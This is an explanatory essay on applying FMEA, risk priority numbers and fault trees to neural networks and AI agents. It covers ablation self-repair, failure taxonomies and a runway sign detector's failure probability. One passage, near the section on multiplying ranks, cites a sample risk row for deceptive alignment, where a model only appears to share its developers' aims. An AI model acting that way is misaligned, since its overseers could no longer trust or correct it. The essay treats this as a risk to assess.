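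For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablation also removes input that later layers use. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Some late feedforward layers that normally lower the score of the leading word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the score would lower it by only about 0.3.

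An FMEA records the total effect, so the analyst would rank such a layer far too low. The row for pump 1 had the same problem, because its system effect is "none" only while pump 2 works. But in the network, nobody designed the backup or measured its capacity.

Part of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before producing scores, language models divide their internal values by a measure of their overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this step alone can hide damage. Suppose the contributions to the right word total 10 and are divided by 5, giving it a score of 2. Removing a head that contributed 1 leaves 9, which would give a score of 1.8 if the divisor stayed at 5. But the values are now smaller overall, so the divisor may fall to 4.6, giving a score of about 1.96.

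Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the rest is not a response to damage either. In their account, some later parts always oppose an earlier one, and ablating the earlier part removes what they were opposing. Suppose the earlier part's signal has strength λ, which is 1 when the part is intact and 0 when its signal is gone. The signal adds 3λ to the right answer's score, and a later neuron adds 0.5 − λ. The score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 with the signal intact and 0.5 without it, so the loss is 2 instead of 3, even though the neuron followed the same rule in both cases.

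To test this, the researchers gradually varied the signal while four language models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on would make the response jump at some signal strength, while a counterweight that is always active would make it change in a straight line. Of 81 later neurons and similar components, 68 responded reliably; 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers had picked components tied to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions do not describe a whole network, and the straight-line relationship holds only within the range of signals that occur naturally.

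Opposition of this kind also appears in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just wrote. This makes it doubtful that compensation is a safety reserve. If it is already active during normal operation, an engineer can't test it by switching it on, as they could with a standby pump.

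The amount of compensation also changes with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and should continue with the other. They ablated attention heads that retrieve the right name until the heads' direct contribution to that name's lead over the wrong one had fallen by 0.5, then measured how much the lead fell at the output.

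| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |

Most of the restoration in the small model came from heads that normally lower the score of the right name. They lower it by about 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so reducing their effect can restore much less of the score there. The evidence covers one narrow task, and no model in the main series has more than 12 billion parameters. Even so, it undermines carrying over failure data from a smaller model in the same range, which works for pumps, because a worksheet based on Pythia-410M would list these heads as harmless.

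### When removing a part improves the output

The slight gain in Pythia-410M suggests a problem with coherence, the assumption that one more failure can never restore correct operation. A higher average score doesn't prove a violation, because the model may already have been giving the right names. Accuracy is better evidence. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a small set of attention heads from the language model SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic questions from 70.40% to 83.50%. Removing the heads must therefore have corrected the model's answers to at least 13.1% of the questions.

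Other models show similar results. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few heads in a model with 15 billion parameters increased the number of correct predictions on one task by up to 271. Removing many more heads made the tested models collapse, so damage can help or hurt. The researchers guess that several circuits compete for the same resources and that the first removals resolve this competition. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a low point during training when small models do worse than chance at choosing the right name. In one of these models, 21 of the 144 heads made the right name more likely when replaced individually. A separately trained model of the same size had 12 such heads.

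In a small example of how this affects a fault tree, head A adds 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, head B subtracts 2, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The network answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Head A | Head B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | −0.5 | Wrong |
| Removed | Works | −1.5 | Wrong |
| Works | Removed | 1.5 | Right |
| Removed | Removed | 0.5 | Right |

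The answer is wrong exactly when B works, and no list of failures can express that. For such cases, fault tree analysts add NOT gates and replace minimal cut sets with prime implicants, the smallest combinations of failed and working parts that guarantee the top event. The only prime implicant here is "B works". This is correct, but it hardly tells the engineer what to do, because B may be indispensable for other inputs. The gains from removing heads in SmolLM3 ranged from 13.10 percentage points on arithmetic to 1.29 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the study does not claim that removing heads helps every model on every task.

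### An intact network that errs

The first row of the table is the most serious for a safety analysis, because both heads work and the answer is still wrong. By the standard definition, a coherent system works whenever all its parts work. The cooling circuit meets this condition, since water flows if the valve is open and the pumps run. A trained network comes with no such guarantee. SmolLM3 answered 29.6% of the arithmetic questions wrongly with every weight at its trained value.

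Invented but plausible figures illustrate the scale of the omission. Suppose a classifier misjudges 2% of images with no hardware fault, a memory bit flips during one image in a billion, and 5% of flips change the answer. Over 100 billion images, bit flips change about five answers, while the intact network makes two billion mistakes. Perfect memory would prevent those five changes, but the product would remain about as dangerous as before, even though the worksheet would be complete and every row acceptable.

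An analyst has to look for these errors in the whole model's output, because only that output has a specification. Looking inside the network for a broken part doesn't help, because when head B pushes towards the wrong answer, it is doing what training made it do.

### Fault trees for software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A program's instructions never break, so a fault tree of broken instructions would be empty even if the program had dangerous flaws. In *Analyzing Software Safety* (1983), Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey instead built the tree from the conditions that would lead the program to produce a hazardous output. The analyst takes that output as the top event, assumes the program has just produced it, and works backwards through the code, asking at each statement what must have been true beforehand. Each branch ends either in a contradiction, which shows that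 the program cannot reach the hazard that way, or in a condition that could occur.

Take the badly programmed pump controller, with a rule that switches the pump off if the temperature reading is above 90 degrees and otherwise leaves it running. The hazard is a pump that the controller switches off while the plant is hot. The program has two branches, so the tree has an OR gate with two inputs:

- The reading was above 90, and the first branch switched the pump off. This is possible whenever the plant gets hot enough.
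- The reading was 90 or below, and the second branch switched the pump off. This is a contradiction, because that branch leaves the pump running.

The analyst has found the flaw without assuming that anything broke or using any probabilities. Leveson and Harvey tried the method on the program that controlled a University of California spacecraft and found a critical failure that substantial testing had missed.

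A neural network is also a program, so in principle the same backward search applies. But every unit that sets negative sums to zero acts as a branch, and 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The conditions at the ends of the tree would be inequalities over thousands of pixel values. In the pump program, by contrast, an engineer can understand "the reading was above 90" and ask how often it happens.

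Aviation, by contrast, does not assign probabilities to software errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 advisory circular on system safety, *System Design and Analysis*, states that it is not feasible to assess how many software errors remain after development and testing. Certification therefore relies on the development process. Developers give each piece of software a level based on how severe the consequences of its failure would be, and higher levels require more thorough reviews and tests. A fault tree can still include software errors to show which hazards they could cause. Some researchers think testers can estimate failure probabilities for learned models by running them on very large samples of realistic inputs.

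### Whether hardware methods suit AI at all

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the broadest objection. Khlaaf wrote this position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023 and posted it to a preprint archive in June 2026. She was responding to proposals to use FMEA and similar techniques for machine learning. She argues that these techniques were developed for random hardware failures, where engineers know what each component should do, how often it fails and how long a repair takes. Software failures are systematic, and Khlaaf argues that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause them. A method that focuses on parts will also miss failures that emerge only in the whole system. She thinks the scale and unpredictability of machine learning models make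 these problems worse.

Khlaaf recommends starting from the harms a system could cause, using general system safety standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E, and defining the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. She accepts FMEA within such a framework as a tool for analyzing component defects.

Her case against part-by-part analysis is strong, and ablation results since 2023 have strengthened it. Damaging one part of a network at a time understates the importance of some parts, gives the wrong sign for the effect of others, and misses the errors the intact model makes. Her supporting contrast between bounded, deterministic hardware and non-deterministic models is weaker, because a trained network's mistakes are mostly repeatable too. Her argument doesn't need this contrast, since repeatable mistakes are systematic failures.

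The objection is weaker against fault trees that don't use numbers. Leveson and Harvey's trees cover only systematic failures, and their logic does not depend on failure rates. A defender of the method can therefore reply that a qualitative tree will still show dangerous paths through a product containing a learned model, as long as the analyst treats the model as one event and knows how the rest of the product is connected.

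Consider a car that brakes for pedestrians. The designers have provided a camera with a neural network and, as a second line of defence, a radar. The car fails to brake if the network misses the pedestrian (M) and the radar channel does not brake either. Radar produces many false alarms, however, so the designers let it brake only for objects that the network has confirmed. The radar channel then fails if the radar itself fails (R) or if the network misses the pedestrian. The tree gives

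No braking = M·(R + M) = M

The second line of defence adds nothing when the network misses someone, just as the second pump added nothing when the shared power supply failed. The analyst can discover this before anyone tests the network, and it holds whatever causes the miss. But the tree ends at M, and to go further the analyst needs to know which pedestrians the network misses and under what conditions.

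## Listing the failure modes of a model and of its training process

An analyst who cannot divide a network into parts can still write an FMEA for it without looking inside. One way is to treat the whole model as a single part, like the valve in the cooling circuit, and list the wrong outputs it can give. Another is to list the mistakes engineers can make while collecting the data and training and testing the model.

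### The model as one item

The worksheet begins with a function, as it did for the valve. For the car's pedestrian detector, the function might be to report the position of every pedestrian within 50 metres, accurate to half a metre, no more than 0.1 seconds after each camera image, and to report nothing else. The detector can break this rule in four ways:

| Failure mode | Example | Effect on the car | Detection while driving |
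|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No report of a person in dark clothing | No braking, possibly a fatal collision | None, unless a later image reveals the person |
| False | A report of a person where there is only a shadow | Sudden braking; the car behind may hit this one | Radar may show nothing at that spot |
| Misplaced | A person on the road reported as on the pavement | No braking, or braking too late | The position jumps from one image to the next |
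| Late | A report 0.3 seconds after the deadline | At 50 km/h, another 4 metres before braking starts | A timer |

The most dangerous failure in the table, missing a person, is also the hardest to detect. The detector outputs nothing both when the street is empty and when it has missed someone, so the rest of the car has no way to distinguish the two cases.

The table has no column for causes. If it had one, the analyst could write "corroded stem" for the valve. For a missed pedestrian, the only comparable entry would be that the weights give the wrong answer for that image, which is true of every error. Analysts therefore tend to list the conditions that trigger the error, such as darkness or a parked van that hides half the person.

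The car industry's standard FMEA handbook, from the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA, lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts this list to products with a learned component and adds an eighth mode, early function. In the adapted list, the modes that apply depend on the type of output. "Exceeding" applies to a distance, because a distance can be too large. It doesn't apply to a speed limit read from a traffic sign, which is one of a fixed set of values, so reading 80 instead of 50 is just a wrong value. For such outputs the paper drops "exceeding" and "degraded" and counts any wrong value as a partial function.

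Campean and colleagues use the example of a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic signs. Drivers of existing systems complain of missed signs and of harsh braking after the car detects a limit that is too low. Campean and colleagues treat the sign recogniser as a black box with two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the point where it starts to apply. They list the failure modes of each output separately and then combine the lists, because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong. This is a good reason to give the outputs separate rows, but it doesn't make their failures statistically independent, since glare in one image could spoil both readings. Campean and colleagues accept that an analyst must allow for any correlation.

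Dropping "degraded" is reasonable for a single image, but the share of wrong readings over a year varies continuously. It may rise if the road authority introduces a new sign design, even though the recogniser hasn't changed. The handbook also counts an incorrect input as a failure of whatever produced it, so a dirty lens is the camera's failure. This rule still attributes the most awkward cases to the network, because the input can be correct but unusual, such as a sharp photograph of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

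Hospitals have a similar method for whole treatment processes. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied it to a simplified workflow in which a model marks possible tumours on a scan and doctors then interpret the result. They score each cause of failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Occurrence runs from failures in less than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%.
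- Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic.
- Lack of detectability runs from a chance of less than 0.0001 that the failure goes unnoticed to a chance of more than 0.2.

The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which tells the team what to deal with first. For a faulty prediction by the model, they give three causes:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | RPN |
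|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

A model is non-robust if a small change to its input can change its output a great deal. Mercolli and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outlines the liver on CT scans. It did well on test images, but a barely visible change to one scan made the outline clearly worse. Without information from the vendor, they assume that the model is not robust. This is cautious and lets a hospital complete the worksheet for any model, but it puts nearly everything that could go wrong inside the network in one row, which doctors can't use to decide which scans to distrust. That row has the highest score, though Mercolli and colleagues stress that the scores are only illustrations.

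Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree. The patient gets a wrong prescription through the model only if the model's output is wrong and the doctors fail to notice, so an AND gate joins the two events. If the doctors' review is reliable, the team can lower the detectability score in the next round. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for instance, would cut the RPN from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. The lower score is legitimate because the RPN describes the workflow, not the network. Mercolli and colleagues add that a single safeguard may not be enough, and recommend that hospitals regularly run the model on their own test set, including corrupted and deliberately misleading scans.

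Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, analysed text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and carried out three FMEAs, each of which took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. They also used STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback between the people and machines in a system.

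| What they analysed | Steps or functions | Failure modes found |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 |
| The product | Text filter, image generator, image filter | 14 |
| An artist's use of the product | Three of seven steps | 11 |

Some of the findings are specific enough to act on. A filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. The product's text filter might also miss Arabic written in Latin letters.

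Rismani and colleagues did not analyse the architecture of the image generator because they found it hard to break into specific components. Zeller gives the same difficulty as one reason the safety of AI systems is hard to assure, in the Siemens slides *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*. In the product worksheet, the generator therefore has one function, to produce 16 images for each prompt. Rismani and colleagues count it as a strength that they needed no details of the model. But the same worksheet would also fit a much better or a much worse generator, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

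### The training process as a production line

The filtering steps are easier to analyse than the generator because each has a purpose that somebody chose. Manufacturers use a version of the method for such cases, the process FMEA, which lists how each step in making a product can go wrong. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, adapted it to machine learning in *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). They divide the work into eleven steps:

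1. Decide what data the model needs and request it
2. Gather the data
3. Import it from its various sources
4. Check its quality
5. Preprocess it (clean it and convert it into a form suitable for training)
6. Train the model
7. Tune its settings
8. Analyse its performance and errors
9. Put it into service
10. Confirm that it works on data it has not seen
11. Study feedback from its use

For each step they give possible failures and known remedies, and they put these into a template. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" prompt the team to think of ways a step can fail. One row reads, slightly shortened:

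| Step | Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases | Standardize data cleaning procedures |

Suppose that some records of pedestrians lack a measured distance, and a cleaning program deletes every incomplete record. If the distance sensor fails mostly on people who are far away, the program removes mostly distant pedestrians, and the detector trains on few examples of them. A standard procedure for missing values doesn't prevent this if it tells every engineer to delete the record, so the team also has to check which kinds of pedestrians are missing from the data.

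Other remedies only partly address their causes. For the choice of a wrong algorithm, the method recommends automated tuning, which mainly adjusts the settings of an algorithm that the engineers have already chosen. The best entries address the cause directly. The team collects an independent test set to avoid testing the model on data too closely related to its training data. It also prevents the model from learning after release, so that the model can't learn something wrong then.

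Schmitt and colleagues' 2025 paper left demonstrating the method on a real case to future work. The follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applying the method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot, and calls it proven. Its four stated contributions do not include a comparison of models built with and without the method, and the people who report the benefits also developed the method. Torc quotes Schmitt as saying his favourite benefit is a shared language for machine learning engineers and safety experts. This benefit is plausible and useful, but it does not show that the method reduces accidents.

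The follow-up also adds two steps. One comes before all the others and covers defining the problem and the hazards of the whole system. The other covers building the "ground truth", the correct answers the model learns from, or the reward signals used instead. The original eleven steps had no separate step for this work, although a model trained on wrong answers will learn to give them.

The steps of the training process are separable, unlike the units of a network. Each step has a purpose, different people can carry them out, and an inspector can check the result of one before the next begins. The path from a faulty step to a dangerous output is much less clear because it runs through training. An engineer can't tell from the cleaning program alone how many more pedestrians the detector will miss, and would have to train the model with and without the deleted records and compare the results.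 The template already lists causes and best practices, but the development team has to fill in the effect on the vehicle.

Carrying out every step of the process as planned would not show that the model is safe. The finished detector could still miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and since no step had failed, no row of the worksheet would account for the misses. A factory can measure a finished part against its drawing, but the nearest equivalent for a network is to test its outputs, which means treating the model as one item again. Schmitt and colleagues present the worksheet as evidence that the development was rigorous and as one part of a larger safety case, the documented argument that a product is safe enough.

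### How complete the lists can be

The pedestrian detector's function was defined tightly enough that four failure modes cover every way of violating it: a report can be missing, unwanted, in the wrong place or late. The list is complete only relative to that definition, which doesn't specify whether a child on a scooter or a person on an advertising poster counts as a pedestrian. In practice, the training examples determine this, often without anyone noticing. Zeller calls this "specification by example".

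The triggering conditions are far more numerous. If an analyst describes a street scene by ten properties, such as lighting, weather, clothing and distance, and gives each five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Most may be harmless, but the worksheet cannot show which ones are harmful. The network may also respond to a property that nobody thought of.

Teams outside machine learning also produce incomplete lists of failure modes. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists of two hospital teams with incidents that staff had already reported. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine involved omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the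 records. The teams were made up of experienced staff who worked with the process every day, whereas a team analysing a new kind of model has less experience to draw on.

The list of outputs is also open-ended for a general-purpose model. A sign recogniser with 15 possible answers has 210 ways of giving one answer in place of another. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and whether an answer is wrong depends on the request. Analysts can still group the failures, but they base the groups on judgement or observed cases, and no definition rules out further groups.

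The problem is worse for agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser and reacts to the results. One widely used list is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for systems of several agents. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), it contains 14 failure modes in three categories. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) listed 65 types, based on 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 recorded on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They inspected 50 of these failures and judged that MAST's modes could not describe 39 of them. The comparison is a little unfair to MAST, which has a narrower subject and divides coordination failures between agents more finely. But a developer who had used its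 14 modes as a complete checklist for any agent would have missed most of the failures reported on GitHub.

The sources also influenced what Li and colleagues found. Research papers emphasised failures of planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports mostly concerned tools, interfaces and the execution of steps. At the GitHub stage, Li and colleagues added a new type only if several records showed the same mechanism. This keeps the list manageable, but it leaves out the one-off cases needed to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of failures seen. If 30 types occur once each among 1,000 failures, the probability is roughly 3%. The estimate holds only while the conditions of use stay the same.

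Researchers test such lists in several ways. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used AI agents to describe the cause of each failed run in one free-form sentence, and the researchers then grouped the sentences into 16 candidate failure modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a stricter check of coverage. Three people described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs before they saw the list, so that it could not steer their descriptions, and the researchers then looked for a matching entry. The researchers also labelled errors in 500 successful runs, without telling the labeller how the runs had ended, to find which errors distinguish failure from success. Such checks can reveal a missing entry only if the failure has already happened and somebody recognised it.

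A list is also of little use if two people put the same failure in different rows. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two people using the 65 types of Li and colleagues reached 0.65 on GitHub failures and 0.72 on failures from papers. In *Repair or Resample?*, three people choosing among four broad categories based on MAST reached 0.62, on a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Two AI models that labelled failures for *BenchTrace* (2026) scored between 0.23 and 0.64 across six tasks. *BenchTrace* attributes the lowest scores to longer and more complicated lists, which suggests that a team may have to trade coverage against consistency.

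*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) shows how much the classification of failures depends on the instructions given to the classifier. A language model classified the reasoning failures of twelve other models in eleven languages, and its agreement with human labellers was only 0.147. When it was given the same instructions as the people, agreement rose to 0.636 on the 106 cases for which it gave a definite label. Some of the apparent model failures were caused by translation errors. Two translations had lost an essential clause, so the models had solved a different problem from the one in the answer key.

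In the same study, 50.1% of the failures fell into more than one category. An FMEA gives each failure mode its own row and frequency. If half of 100 failures have two labels each, the counts in the rows add up to 150, and a team that fixes one failure mode can't tell how many failures will disappear. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) widens the worksheet to cover data, models, tools, staff, attackers and governance. This makes omissions less likely but overlaps more likely, because unclear responsibilities in an organisation can let almost any technical fault through.

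### Multiplying ranks

Ranking failures by RPN can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one failure could kill someone but is rare and usually noticed in time, so it scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection. Another is moderate, scoring 4 on all three scales. The first has an RPN of 40 and the second 64, so a team that works down the list will deal with the moderate failure first.

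The scores are ranks, so they put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are. On the occurrence scale of Mercolli and colleagues, rank 10 is ten times rank 1, but the frequencies at the two ends differ by a factor of at least 500. The numbers are also arbitrary. Labelling the top severity rank 20 instead of 10 would keep the ranks in the same order, but the fatal failure would then score 80 and move to the top of the list.

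Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, describe further defects in the RPN. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and 24 different combinations of scores give an RPN of 120. Small disagreements about a score can also have large effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give an RPN of 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

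*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that when staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes separately, their scores for 17 of them differed by more than five points on at least one scale. The staff then agreed on scores in a meeting, where they also removed two failure modes and added four. Scores within a single worksheet can also seem inconsistent. In the worksheet of Mercolli and colleagues, none of the three causes of faulty model output has an occurrence score above 3, but faulty output has a score of 6 where it is listed as a cause of the doctors' mistakes.

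For some proposed failure modes of AI, the scores are little more than guesses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample row for training with human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, where the model only appears to share its developers' aims. Its severity is listed as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and its chance of detection as extremely low. Those ratings might translate to scores of 10, 2 and 10, for an RPN of 200, below the 240 for the non-robust tumour finder. But if the occurrence score could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the RPN could be anywhere from 100 to 500. Severity also stops at 10, so if the scale already gives a single death its top rank, a worldwide disaster can't score higher.

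The car industry's AIAG and VDA handbook of 2019 replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a set of tables in which the team looks up the priority for its combination of scores, according to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*. The ML FMEA template of 2025 still has a column for the RPN. The follow-up of 2026 introduces new criteria for all three scores, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. A lookup table can ensure that a rare fatal failure ranks above a moderate one, but the team still has to supply an occurrence score. For a pedestrian detector, that score depends on where the car will drive. The same network may score 2 in a sunny suburb and 7 in a city with long, dark winters.

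## Giving a learned model a probability in a fault tree

To calculate a risk, a fault tree that treats the whole model as one event, like M in the pedestrian example, needs a probability for that event. A trained network with fixed weights seems not to have one, because it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The chance comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will take next, and the network is wrong about some images and right about others. Its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

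Failure probability = sum of Pr(x) over every input x on which the model errs

Suppose a pedestrian detector meets only four kinds of scene, and is always right or always wrong about each kind.

| Scene | Detector | Share in a sunny suburb | Share in a northern city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry road | Right | 0.9000 | 0.5500 |
| Daylight, wet road | Right | 0.0975 | 0.4000 |
| Low sun behind the pedestrian | Wrong | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |
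| Dark street, dark clothing | Wrong | 0.0005 | 0.0400 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.0025** | **0.0500** |

The same weights fail twenty times as often in the city. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution, just as the badly programmed pump failed more often in a hotter climate.

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They pointed out that a program is simply correct or incorrect, but its errors occur at unpredictable times because its surroundings feed it an unpredictable sequence of inputs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could predict reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another. Converting between environments is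 easy in the table only because the detector's result for each scene is known. For a real detector, the analyst has neither the complete list of scenes nor the results, and has to estimate the sum from a sample.

### A runway sign detector as a basic event

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) puts such a number into the fault tree of an aircraft warning system. The system detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew when they get close to one. A neural network checks each camera image for a sign, and a counting rule confirms the sign if at least six of twelve results are positive. If the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images, the crew gets no alert.

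The top event is a malfunction of the alert. Faults in the warning display, the braking controller and other hardware can cause it, as can a malfunction of the sign detector, which is a single basic event in the tree. Pai leaves out errors in conventional software, as aviation practice recommends. He includes the detector but acknowledges that this departs from convention because the event represents insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure.

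The limit on the detector's failure probability is derived from the fault tree's top event, a missing alert. This counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for the signs, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 0.001 per flight hour. An earlier assessment of the system allotted the detector 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the limit becomes 0.0002 per taxi operation.

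Pai then works out how often the network may miss the sign in one image. If it misses with probability p in every image, independently of the others, then

P(detector fails) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. (The general formula in the paper has n − 1 as its last exponent, a misprint for n − i.) With p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Eight or more add about 0.000003. The total is 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. The detector would reach the limit at a miss rate of about 0.124, and Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin.

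A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten therefore gives a detector that overlooks only one sign in 20,000. The calculation is the same as for the two pumps, but with seven factors instead of two.

The calculation covers only cases where a sign is present, the camera works and nothing nearby looks like a sign. It leaves out false positives in single images, and Pai says this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

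### Twelve images in about a second

The design requires the detector to work from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and then 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. They show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. A deterministic network makes the dependence stronger, because it would give the same answer twelve times if the view did not change at all.

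Pai concedes that successive results are not independent. He does not calculate what difference this makes, but a standard extension of his formula, the beta-binomial model, gives an idea. In this model, each encounter with a sign has its own miss rate, high in glare and low in good light, and all twelve images share it. The miss rates vary between encounters around an average of 0.1. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two images of the same sign, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Then

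P(detector fails) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · B(i + a, 12 − i + b) / B(a, b)

with a = 0.1 × (1/ρ − 1) and b = 0.9 × (1/ρ − 1), where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The average miss rate is 0.1 in every row of this table:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the miss rate between encounters | P(detector fails) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
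| 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 41 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of just over 0.01 raises the detector's failure rate to the limit. At 0.02, the images are still nearly independent by most standards, with miss rates mostly between 0.06 and 0.14, but the detector fails twice as often as the limit allows. At 0.1, the network would need an average miss rate of about 0.009 to meet the limit, less than a tenth of the rate Pai permits. With full correlation, twelve images give no more protection than one. Pai gives no measured correlation, so we cannot tell which row describes the real detector. The figures also assume that the miss rate varies between encounters according to a beta distribution, and a different distribution would change them.

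Dependence matters even more where only an unbroken run of misses is dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped car. The software stops tracking the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability of missing the next fourteen images is 0.1¹⁴, which is negligible. If it still misses 10% overall, but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 0.025.

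### Whether the requirements are enough

Pai replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must check a finished detector on real, dependent sequences of images. This rule is sound, and it answers the objection that he has assumed something false about the detector in service. But he also claims that his requirements are the minimum needed, and that a detector verified against them will meet the safety limit. He reasons that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong.

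Clustered misses also lie between those extremes, and they are worse than random misses with the same average. The claim holds if testers check the first requirement on Pai's list, but only because that requirement is the 0.0002 limit itself. It does not hold for the requirements on single images, which the team training the network would try to meet.

Suppose glare affects one sign in a hundred, and the network misses all twelve images of that sign. It misses 5% of the images of other signs at random. The average miss rate is then 0.0595, which is below 0.1. Pai also sets a cap of 0.187 on the share of misses in a set of twelve, which he calculates as the mean plus one standard deviation. For this network, the mean plus one standard deviation is 0.173. The network meets the image-level requirements, but the detector fails at one sign in a hundred, which is fifty times the limit.

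The detector can also work when the network doesn't meet the requirements. A network that missed exactly every fourth image would have a miss rate of 0.25, well over the permitted 0.1, but it would miss only three of any twelve images, so the detector would never fail. The miss rate of 0.1 is best understood as a design target for the training team, while the safety claim depends on tests of complete encounters.

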